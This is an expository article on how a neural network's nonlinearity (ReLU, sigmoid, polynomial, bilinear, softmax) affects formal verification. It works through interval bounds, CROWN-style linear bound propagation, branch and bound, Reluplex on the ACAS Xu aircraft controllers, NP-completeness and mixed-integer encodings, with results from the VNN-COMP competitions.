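# How a neural network's nonlinearity affects whether its behavior can be formally verified

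## What it means to verify a network, and where the nonlinearity enters

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a given set. The practice grew out of program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to a 1949 paper where Alan Turing proved a short factorial routine correct, instruction by instruction. Researchers began verifying neural networks much later, mostly for uses where a wrong output could hurt someone, such as aircraft collision avoidance or traffic sign recognition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest round of a contest that has compared verification tools since 2020.

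A neural network alternates linear layers, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add constants, with nonlinear operations. With almost any non-polynomial function as the nonlinearity, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. The nonlinear operations also cause nearly all the difficulty in verification. The designer's choice of nonlinear function affects which proof methods apply and how large a network those methods can handle.

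### The verification problem

Let $f$ be the network and $C$ the set of allowed inputs. A specification consists of $C$ and a condition on the outputs. We can express the condition as a single number $h(x)$, computed from $f(x)$, that is positive exactly when the condition holds. Verification then means proving that $h(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in $C$. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) state the problem this way in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*.

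The standard instance is local robustness. Take an image $x_0$ that a classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, and a perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The set $C$ holds every image in which no pixel value differs from its counterpart in $x_0$ by more than $\epsilon$, so $C$ is a box with one dimension per pixel value. The network gives each class a score, and $h$ is the margin by which class $c$ beats its closest rival:

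$$h(x) = \min_{i \neq c}\,\bigl(f_c(x) - f_i(x)\bigr).$$

If $h$ is positive on the whole box, no perturbation within the box changes the answer. Color-image benchmarks in the 2026 competition use small radii, such as 1/255 and 8/255, which are one and eight steps on the usual 256-level scale.

Testing cannot settle a question like this because there are too many inputs to try. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 grayscale digit can stay the same or move one gray level up or down, there are already $3^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{374}$. Finding one misclassified image would refute the property, but even a million correct classifications would not prove that the remaining images are classified correctly. A verifier therefore has to treat all of $C$ together. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate, which is a computed bound or proof that covers every allowed input.

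Local robustness became the standard partly because it is easy to state. It requires only that the network's answer stay the same for inputs near a particular image of a seven, so nobody has to define what a seven looks like. The weakness of defining the property around one image is that a certificate covers only that image's neighborhood, and each new image must be verified separately.

Other properties range over all inputs. A network that prices houses should be monotonic, so that extra floor area never lowers the price. A small network meant to replace a big one should agree with it on all inputs, or at least on those that matter. Albarghouthi points out that most combinations of pixels are noise, on which agreement is pointless. Monotonicity and agreement both involve comparing two runs, which the field's common query language could not express directly until its second version, described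 in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). One benchmark family in the 2026 competition, cersyve, contains safety conditions that must hold over the entire bounded state space of a control task. Its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, whereas the properties for the big image classifiers in the same contest cover only the surroundings of particular pictures. Albarghouthi argues that choosing which properties to verify may be harder than proving them.

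### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it answers every question it accepts with either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in $C$ that violates the condition. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown".

A verifier must be sound for its results to count as proofs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that it is easy to build a tool that confirms every true property, by having it search for a counterexample and return "true" whenever it finds none. Such a tool will also confirm many false properties. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, works much like this. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs it can find, and reports a property as proved if those outputs stay within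 the limits. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organizers award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one.

A verification tool can give wrong answers even when its method has been proved sound, because the software can have bugs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with one incorrect result according to Ladner and colleagues. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no incorrect results; its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. NeuralSAT and nnenum had 94 and 58 incorrect results, counting missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. The tools may have produced more false proofs than these counts include, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems beforehand, and the organizers catch a false proof only when another tool produces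 a valid counterexample.

A proof may also fail to hold for the running program, because verifiers analyze a function of real numbers while the deployed network computes in floating point, where the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, for example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0, and $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and switch to other behavior in a chosen deployment environment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. A certificate for the real-valued network is therefore strong evidence about the deployed one, but not strictly a proof.

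### Why linear networks are easy, and five ways to stop being linear

Suppose a network had no nonlinear operations at all. Two linear layers in a row compute

$$W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

which is one linear layer. Any number of them collapse in the same way, so $h(x) = w \cdot x + b$ for some weights $w$ and constant $b$. On the box of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$, its minimum is

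$$w \cdot x_0 + b - \epsilon \sum_j |w_j|,$$

since each input can move, independently of the others, to whichever end of its range lowers $h$. The formula is exact and takes one pass over the weights. Verification of a linear network is sound, complete and practically free.

A nonlinear operation between the layers blocks the collapse, and how badly depends on the operation.

The most studied nonlinearities are piecewise-linear. ReLU, which returns the larger of its input and zero, has two straight pieces, and max pooling, common in image networks, has a few more. Once we know which piece every neuron is on, the whole network is linear, but $n$ ReLU neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations of pieces. Exact solvers can search these combinations, for instance by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimization with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.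 The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it stays NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons.

Smooth activations, such as the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, tanh, and GELU (a rounded relative of ReLU), are curves without kinks, so there are no linear pieces to enumerate. Exact verification leads to constraints with exponentials in them, and whether any algorithm can always decide those depends on contested mathematical hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues therefore study a version with a tolerance $\delta$, where the verifier need only distinguish networks with some output within $\delta$ of the forbidden region from networks whose outputs all stay more than $2\delta$ away. That problem is NP-complete for all the common smooth activations, even at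 width six, which puts smooth networks with this tolerance in the same worst-case class as ReLU networks.

Polynomial networks use an activation such as squaring, which makes every output a polynomial in the inputs. Exact verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which most theorists believe is harder than NP-complete problems.

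A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input elementwise and has no other nonlinearity. Its outputs are polynomials of degree two, and each product can be written in terms of squares, as $ab = \tfrac14\bigl((a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\bigr)$. But a product takes two arguments, so a verifier has to enclose a curved surface instead of the curve it would enclose for squaring.

Softmax, finally, turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

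$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A softmax at the end of a classifier preserves the order of the scores, so a robustness proof can drop it. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have a softmax in the middle of every attention layer and multiply its outputs by other quantities that also depend on the input, so a proof has to account for it.

We can infer little from worst-case complexity classes about how hard a particular trained network is to verify. Practical verifiers start from bounds, and some families of nonlinearity can be bounded much more tightly than others.

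### Interval bounds and a toy network

The bound that takes the least computation comes from replacing every number in the network's calculation with a range. For a weighted sum, the sign of each weight determines which end of the input range contributes to the minimum and which to the maximum. An increasing function such as ReLU or tanh maps the two ends of a range to the two ends of the new range. For a product of two ranges, the new range runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. The range at each step contains every value that can occur there, so the final range contains every possible output, which makes the method sound.

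A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the families:

$$g(x) = s(x_1 + x_2) + s(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1],$$

where $s$ is the activation. The task is to prove an upper bound on $g$, the smaller the better. For the bilinear case, take the product $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$ instead of the sum.

Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ range over $[-2, 2]$. ReLU maps this range to $[0, 2]$, and adding two such ranges gives $[0, 4]$. For tanh, the upper end of each range is $\tanh 2 \approx 0.964$. Squaring, which is not an increasing function, maps $[-2, 2]$ onto $[0, 4]$. For the bilinear variant, the product rule gives $[-4, 4]$.

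| Nonlinearity | Range of each hidden term | Interval upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 to 2 | 4 |
| tanh | −0.964 to 0.964 | 1.928 |
| squaring | 0 to 4 | 8 |
| bilinear variant | −2 to 2 (each factor) | 4 |

Each row of the table bounds a different function, so the rows do not rank the nonlinearities. The relevant measure is how far each bound lies above the true maximum. All four bounds are loose because interval arithmetic keeps the ranges of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ but discards the connection between them. The sum reaches 2 only when both inputs equal 1, and the difference is then 0. Albarghouthi's smallest example of this is a network that computes $x + (-x)$. Its output is always zero, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 the interval method returns $[-1, 1]$. Sharper methods, described case by case below, lower all four bounds.

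In deep networks, the bounds get looser from layer to layer. How loose they get also depends on how the network was trained. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general but become tight when the network is trained to make them tight.

### Linear bound propagation

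To keep the connection between values, a verifier can carry expressions in place of numbers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, gave the general recipe, called CROWN. For each nonlinear neuron, first find the range its input can take, by running the same procedure on the layers before it. Then choose two straight lines that enclose the activation over that range, one below it and one above. This is a relaxation: it replaces the exact curve by a larger, easier set that contains it. (Other relaxations use other sets, among them semidefinite ones, which work with matrices of products.)

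The verifier then starts at the output and substitutes backward. Write $z_i$ for the outputs of layer $i$. Suppose that so far we have $h(x) \ge A_i z_i + c$, and that the lines for layer $i$ give

$$\underline{a}_i z_{i-1} + \underline{b}_i \;\le\; z_i \;\le\; \overline{a}_i z_{i-1} + \overline{b}_i.$$

Split the coefficients $A_i$ into their positive entries $A_i^+$ and their negative entries $A_i^-$. Then

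$$h(x) \;\ge\; \bigl(A_i^+ \underline{a}_i + A_i^- \overline{a}_i\bigr) z_{i-1} + A_i^+ \underline{b}_i + A_i^- \overline{b}_i + c.$$

The substitution uses the lower line when a coefficient is positive and the upper line when it is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. At a linear layer the two lines coincide, so the substitution is exact. Once the substitution reaches the input, the bound is $h(x) \ge A_0 x + c$. The formula for linear networks gives the minimum of the right-hand side over the box, $A_0 x_0 - \epsilon \lVert A_0 \rVert_1 + c$, where $\lVert A_0 \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

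A one-neuron example shows the advantage of the linear method. Let $h(x) = x + 1.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, and suppose we want to prove that $h(x) > 0$. Interval arithmetic allows $x$ to be $-1$ while $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 1, so its lower bound is $-0.8$, which is too low to prove the property. In the linear method, the coefficient of ReLU is negative, so we need an upper line, and the line through the two ends of the curve is $(x+1)/2$. Substituting it gives $h(x) \ge x/2 + 0.7$, which is at least 0.2 on the whole range. This proves the property, and in this case 0.2 is also the exact minimum of $h$.

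The method works for any function that lines can enclose, and it is fast. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues certified a radius for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method's weakness is the gap between the lines, which grows as the input range widens and as the curve bends more sharply.

### Branch and bound

A negative lower bound leaves two possibilities: either the property is false, or the bound is too loose. Take $h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2 + 0.1$ on $[-1, 1]$, with the constant 0 as the lower line for ReLU. The result is a bound of $-0.4$, hence "unknown". Now split the range at zero. On the left half ReLU is exactly 0 and $h(x) = 0.1 - x/2$. On the right half ReLU is exactly $x$ and $h(x) = 0.1 + x/2$. Both are at least 0.1, and the property is proved. (The lower line $x/2$ would have done it without a split, and α,β-CROWN in fact adjusts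 its lines by gradient ascent before it starts splitting.)

Branch and bound repeats this step. It bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved, and splits the others again, until none are left or one of them yields a counterexample. A split can divide the input set or, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, fix the sign of a single neuron's input. The parts do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of them at once. The best tools in the 2026 competition again combined fast linear bounds with branch and bound. But the number of parts can double with every round.

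A ReLU neuron needs only one split, at zero, because it is linear on each side. A network has finitely many neurons, so the splitting ends, and a verifier that solves the remaining linear problems exactly is complete. A sigmoid is still curved after a split, so each split narrows the gap between its bounding lines without closing it. When the true minimum of $h$ is very close to zero, the loop can run for a very long time. A sigmoid also has no obvious point at which to split it, so Shi and colleagues compute good points in advance and store them in a table, choosing for each input range the point that leaves the least area between the lines.

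## ReLU networks solved exactly: the ACAS Xu aircraft controllers

A ReLU network has finitely many linear cases, so a verifier can in principle settle any question about it by working through them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this work for 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

ACAS Xu had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which do not constitute a proof.

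Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. The network then scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Every network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU neurons in total and about 13,000 parameters.

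The networks are tiny, but the properties cover wide ranges of situations. Property 3, for instance, covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, with both aircraft moving at 960 feet per second or more. In all these situations, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The property describes what the controller should do, whereas local robustness does not.

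### Putting off the choice between cases

A network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of linear cases, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. Simplex starts from a candidate solution that may violate some of the limits on its variables and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output, and at first allows pairs of values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It repairs these pairs the same way it repairs violated limits.

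For example, suppose the solver must find an $x$ between 0 and 1 for which a network computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ outputs at least 0.5. All variables start at zero. The output is too low, so the solver raises both it and the first ReLU's output to 0.5, which keeps the sum correct. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is impossible, so the solver raises its input to 0.5 as well. This forces $x = 0.5$ and gives the second ReLU an input of $-0.5$, which agrees with its output of 0. The solver has found an answer without splitting into cases.

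Some neurons violate the ReLU function again after each repair. After five repairs of the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into two branches, one with the neuron's input at or above zero and one with it at or below zero. Each split narrows the range of one variable, and the linear equations then narrow the ranges of others, which often determines which case other neurons are in. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined the case for all the rest.

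### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times are totals over the networks that Reluplex finished.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
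| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
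| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a narrower range of situations: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable behavior, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a real defect, since the network's output did not match the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

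These proofs cover only single advisories, so they do not establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Reluplex also computes in floating point, so rounding errors could invalidate a proof. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and resets its equations when the error exceeds $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues say this makes the results more trustworthy but does not guarantee soundness.

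The same networks are still a benchmark in the yearly verification competition. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues report 186 problems, including the first four properties checked on all 45 networks. Each problem had a limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, a verifier developed mainly at the French research institute CEA-List, each solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. PyRAT proved property 1 on each of the 45 networks in under three seconds, not counting startup. Reluplex had run out of time on property 7. Judging by the order in which the organizers list the problems, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to it in 0.37 seconds.

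Part of the gain comes from graphics processors and from the linear bounds that verifiers have since adopted. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that tries linear bounds without case splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true properties. It also helps that the networks have only five inputs, because a verifier can then split the input set instead of the neurons, a strategy PyRAT has for small problems. An image with thousands of pixel values has far too many dimensions for this.

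### Why the problem is NP-complete

Verification may not be this fast for another ReLU network, even a small one. Katz and colleagues showed that a verifier for ReLU networks can solve 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or".

The translation is short. Write 1 for true, 0 for false, and $1 - x$ for "not $x$". The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes

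$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\bigr),$$

which is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU caps the value at 1, so a clause with three true parts cannot make up for a false clause elsewhere. With $n$ clauses, the sum of the $y$ values is $n$ exactly when every clause holds.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the property excludes those values by requiring $t(x) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ to be at most zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to ½ at the midpoint and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$, so only the two ends meet the requirement. (Katz and colleagues' published construction for this step also allows $x = ½$, but replacing it with $t$ repairs the proof.) An input that meets both requirements is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A fast algorithm for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore give a fast algorithm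 for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that is quick to check. For the question "is there a counterexample?", the natural evidence is the counterexample itself, and Katz and colleagues use it to argue that the problem is in NP. Their argument needs one more step, because a counterexample might have coordinates with endlessly many digits. Since the activation has finitely many linear pieces, we can instead write down which piece each neuron is on, which for ReLU takes one bit per neuron. The network, the input set and the violated condition then form a system of linear inequalities. If this system has a solution, it has one with reasonably few digits, and linear programming finds it in polynomial time.

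The argument fails for a sigmoid, which has no linear pieces. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that two questions are equivalent: whether any algorithm can always verify networks with sigmoid, tanh and similar activations exactly, and a question about the exponential function that Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s, which was still open when the paper was written.

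A single input is enough to show that a property is false, but some true properties have no short proof of any kind unless NP and coNP, two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different, are the same. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million case splits for its proofs of property 1. The asymmetry also appears in SAT ReLU, a benchmark from the 2026 competition that consists of 100 random 3-SAT problems with 2 to 100 variables each, translated into networks much as above. Half of the problems have solutions. Two of the tools, NNV and n2v, found all 50 solutions but could not prove any of the other 50 problems unsolvable. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100, though dedicated SAT solvers would find formulas of this size easy.

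As with smooth activations, the ReLU problem remains NP-complete when some error is allowed. According to earlier work that Isac and colleagues build on, this holds for computing a network's maximum output to within an error of $\epsilon$ (here a tolerance on the output, not a perturbation radius). Isac and colleagues add that any specification made of linear conditions reduces to a problem of this form.

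We can see the reason for ReLU from the 3-SAT network. If we subtract $n \cdot t(x_j)$ from the sum of the $y$ values for every input $x_j$, rounding an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, because the penalty it removes is at least as large as any drop in that sum. The maximum output is therefore the largest number of clauses that can hold at once, which is $n$ if the formula has a solution and at most $n - 1$ if it has none. An algorithm that computed the maximum to within 0.4 would determine whether the formula has a solution.

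### One binary variable per neuron

Instead of building a special solver, we can translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program and hand it to a general optimizer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the encoding in its tight form. Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU and $y$ its output, and suppose we already know bounds $l \le z \le u$ with $l < 0 < u$. One binary variable $a$ records which case holds:

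$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The constraints encode the two pieces of ReLU exactly. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y = z$, so the first requires $z \ge 0$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$, so the second requires $z \le 0$.

The toy network $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ on $[-1, 1]^2$, for which interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 4, needs two binary variables. Both ReLU inputs have bounds $l = -2$ and $u = 2$. The four combinations give:

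| $a_1, a_2$ | $g$ equals | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| 1, 0 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| 0, 1 | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact maximum is 2. An optimizer tries not to visit all the combinations. It first lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, and splits on a binary variable only where the resulting bound is not good enough. For a single ReLU, this relaxation replaces the two pieces by the triangle between them and the line

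$$y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

At $z = 0$, where ReLU returns 0, the line allows $y$ to be as large as $-ul/(u - l)$. This gap widens as $l$ and $u$ move apart, so loose bounds slow the solver down.

The toy network shows the effect. Suppose we want to prove that $g$ never exceeds 2. With the correct bounds of $-2$ and 2, the line is $y \le z/2 + 1$, and the first linear program gives an upper bound of 3. Setting $a_1 = 0$ lowers the bound to 2, which finishes that branch. Setting $a_1 = 1$ leaves it at 3, and one more split, on $a_2$, completes the proof after five linear programs. If we knew only that the ReLU inputs lie between $-10$ and 10, the constraints would still describe the same network exactly, but the first bound would be 11, the branch $a_1 = 0$ would give 6 instead of 2, and the solver would have to visit every combination, solving seven linear programs in total. Two extra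 programs matter little here, but the extra branches multiply in a network with hundreds of neurons.

Loose bounds may also explain an early result that made this approach look hopeless. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the commercial optimizer Gurobi on eight simple properties of the aircraft networks. Gurobi solved three within a second each but timed out on the other five after four hours, failing whenever it had to split. However, their encoding used one very large constant in place of each neuron's $l$ and $u$, which makes the relaxation almost uninformative.

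Tjeng and colleagues put most of their effort into computing the bounds $l$ and $u$. Their verifier computes them only for images within the perturbation radius. It starts with interval arithmetic, then uses linear programming, which is slower but gives tighter bounds, only for neurons whose interval bounds still contain zero. Tighter bounds would not help with the other neurons, because the verifier already knows whether each one is active or inactive.

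They measured what each step contributes on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average, nearly all of it spent computing bounds. The search took 0.08 seconds, and for at least half the images it explored no branches. Without the intervals-first step, computing the bounds took about twice as long. When they computed the bounds over all possible images rather than only those within the radius, the average search grew from 2 branches to 650 and from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds.

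The verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. It also handled image networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues found a misclassified perturbation within radius 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. No one had determined such a figure exactly before.

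### Stable neurons, and training for more of them

Networks with 100,000 neurons were manageable, even though Reluplex had needed days for 300 neurons. This was partly because the software was better, but the number of neurons is also a poor measure of difficulty. If $l \ge 0$, a neuron passes its input through unchanged for every allowed network input, and if $u \le 0$, it always returns zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, meaning that it behaves linearly over the whole input set, so it needs no binary variable. Only unstable neurons, with $l < 0 < u$, add cases. If we shrink the toy network's input set to $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between $-0.4$ and 0.4, both ReLU inputs stay above zero, so the network computes $2x_1$ and there are no cases to search.

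Most neurons are stable when the perturbation radius is small, but few are stable across the large regions that many of the aircraft properties cover. Katz and colleagues also ran local robustness checks on one aircraft network, and the proof times depended heavily on the radius. At one test point, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1.

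The weights matter as well as the radius, and training determines the weights. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to be both robust and easy to verify. They first made many of the weights zero. This narrows the ranges of the neurons' inputs, since each weight adds to the width of the range in proportion to its size, and it alone made some previously intractable problems solvable. They then penalized weights that make the product $l \cdot u$ negative, which is exactly when a neuron is unstable. This made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. The networks still used ReLU, and the worst-case complexity did not change.

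The reverse is possible too. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and produces another that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. To see how this can be done, take a stable neuron whose input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is $z$. The expression

$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z)$$

also equals $z$, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. The 2026 competition included 120 problems from this source, some on the original networks and some on the altered ones, with aircraft controllers among the originals. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120. PyRAT, which had solved every one of the standard aircraft problems, solved 94.

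## ReLU image classifiers: bound propagation with branch and bound

Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier spent nearly all its time computing bounds on individual neurons, often by solving linear programs. Most leading verifiers for large ReLU classifiers save that time by combining linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

### From a triangle to two lines

For an unstable neuron with input range $l < 0 < u$, the tightest convex relaxation is the triangle between the two pieces of ReLU and the line joining their ends. (A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.) A linear program can use all three sides of the triangle, but CROWN substitutes a single expression for each ReLU, so it can use only one line above and one below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line can be any line $y = \alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between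 0 and 1, because $\alpha z$ is never larger than $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

CROWN chooses the slope that leaves the least area between the two lines. That area is

$$\tfrac12 (u - l)\bigl(u - \alpha(u + l)\bigr),$$

so the best slope is 1 when $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and 0 when it is smaller. For a neuron with inputs between $-1$ and 3, a slope of 1 leaves an area of 2 and a slope of 0 leaves 6. The triangle itself has an area of 1.5.

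In the toy network $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ on $[-1,1]^2$, each ReLU has the upper line $z/2 + 1$, where $z$ is its input. Adding the two lines cancels $x_2$ and gives $g(x) \le x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3, the same bound as the first linear program gave.

Splitting on the signs of the ReLU inputs lowers the bound to the true maximum of 2, in three cases:

| Case | Upper bound on $g$ | Largest value on the box |
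|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ | 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 |

Bound propagation with branch and bound splits the same neurons in the same order as the mixed-integer solver did, but each step takes only a substitution instead of solving a linear program.

### Slopes, multipliers and cuts

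The α in α,β-CROWN stands for the slopes of the lower lines. The slope with the least area is not always the one that gives the best final bound. For the earlier example $h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2 + 0.1$ on $[-1, 1]$, a lower line with slope $\alpha$ gives

$$h(x) \ge (\alpha - \tfrac12)x + 0.1 \ge 0.1 - |\alpha - \tfrac12|.$$

Slopes of 0 and 1 both minimize the area, but they give a bound of only $-0.4$. Gradient ascent moves the slope to ½, which raises the bound to 0.1 and proves the property. In a real network, the verifier tunes the slopes of all unstable neurons together, including the slopes it uses to bound the inner layers. Every combination of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time and remain sound.

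The β stands for multipliers that enforce the splits. Fixing a neuron's sign makes its ReLU linear, but it also restricts the inputs, and plain bound propagation ignores that restriction. Suppose that in one branch of the toy problem both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are at most zero, and that we need an upper bound on $x_1$. The box alone allows $x_1 = 1$. For any nonnegative $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, however,

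$$x_1 \le x_1 - \beta_1(x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2(x_1 - x_2),$$

because both subtracted terms are at most zero in this branch. With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is exactly 0, so $x_1$ cannot be positive. The verifier finds good multipliers by gradient ascent too, along with the slopes.

Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that rule out points of the relaxation without ruling out any counterexample. GCP-CROWN, another part of the tool, uses multipliers of the same kind to bring these constraints, which can involve several neurons at once, into bound propagation. A general optimizer can supply the cuts, but calling one is slow for large networks. BICCOS instead derives cuts from branches that the verifier has already proved. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists it among that year's additions.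 Suppose the verifier has proved the branch where neuron 7 is active, neuron 12 is inactive and neuron 30 is active. BICCOS checks whether the proof still works without the condition on neuron 30. If it does, no counterexample has neuron 7 active and neuron 12 inactive. With binary variables that equal 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, this is the constraint $a_7 \le a_{12}$, which also helps in branches where neuron 30 is inactive.

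A later addition, Clip-and-Verify, discards the parts of a branch where the property is already proven. If a linear bound on some branch is $h(x) \ge x + 0.5$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, the bound is positive for every $x$ above $-0.5$, so the property holds there and the verifier only has to keep checking inputs from $-1$ to $-0.5$. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this can cut the running time by more than half when verifying that a neural controller is stable.

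The verifier must also choose which neuron to split, and a poor choice can double the number of branches while barely improving the bound. Computing the new bound for every candidate would take too long, so Shi and colleagues use linear bounds the verifier already has to estimate the improvement.

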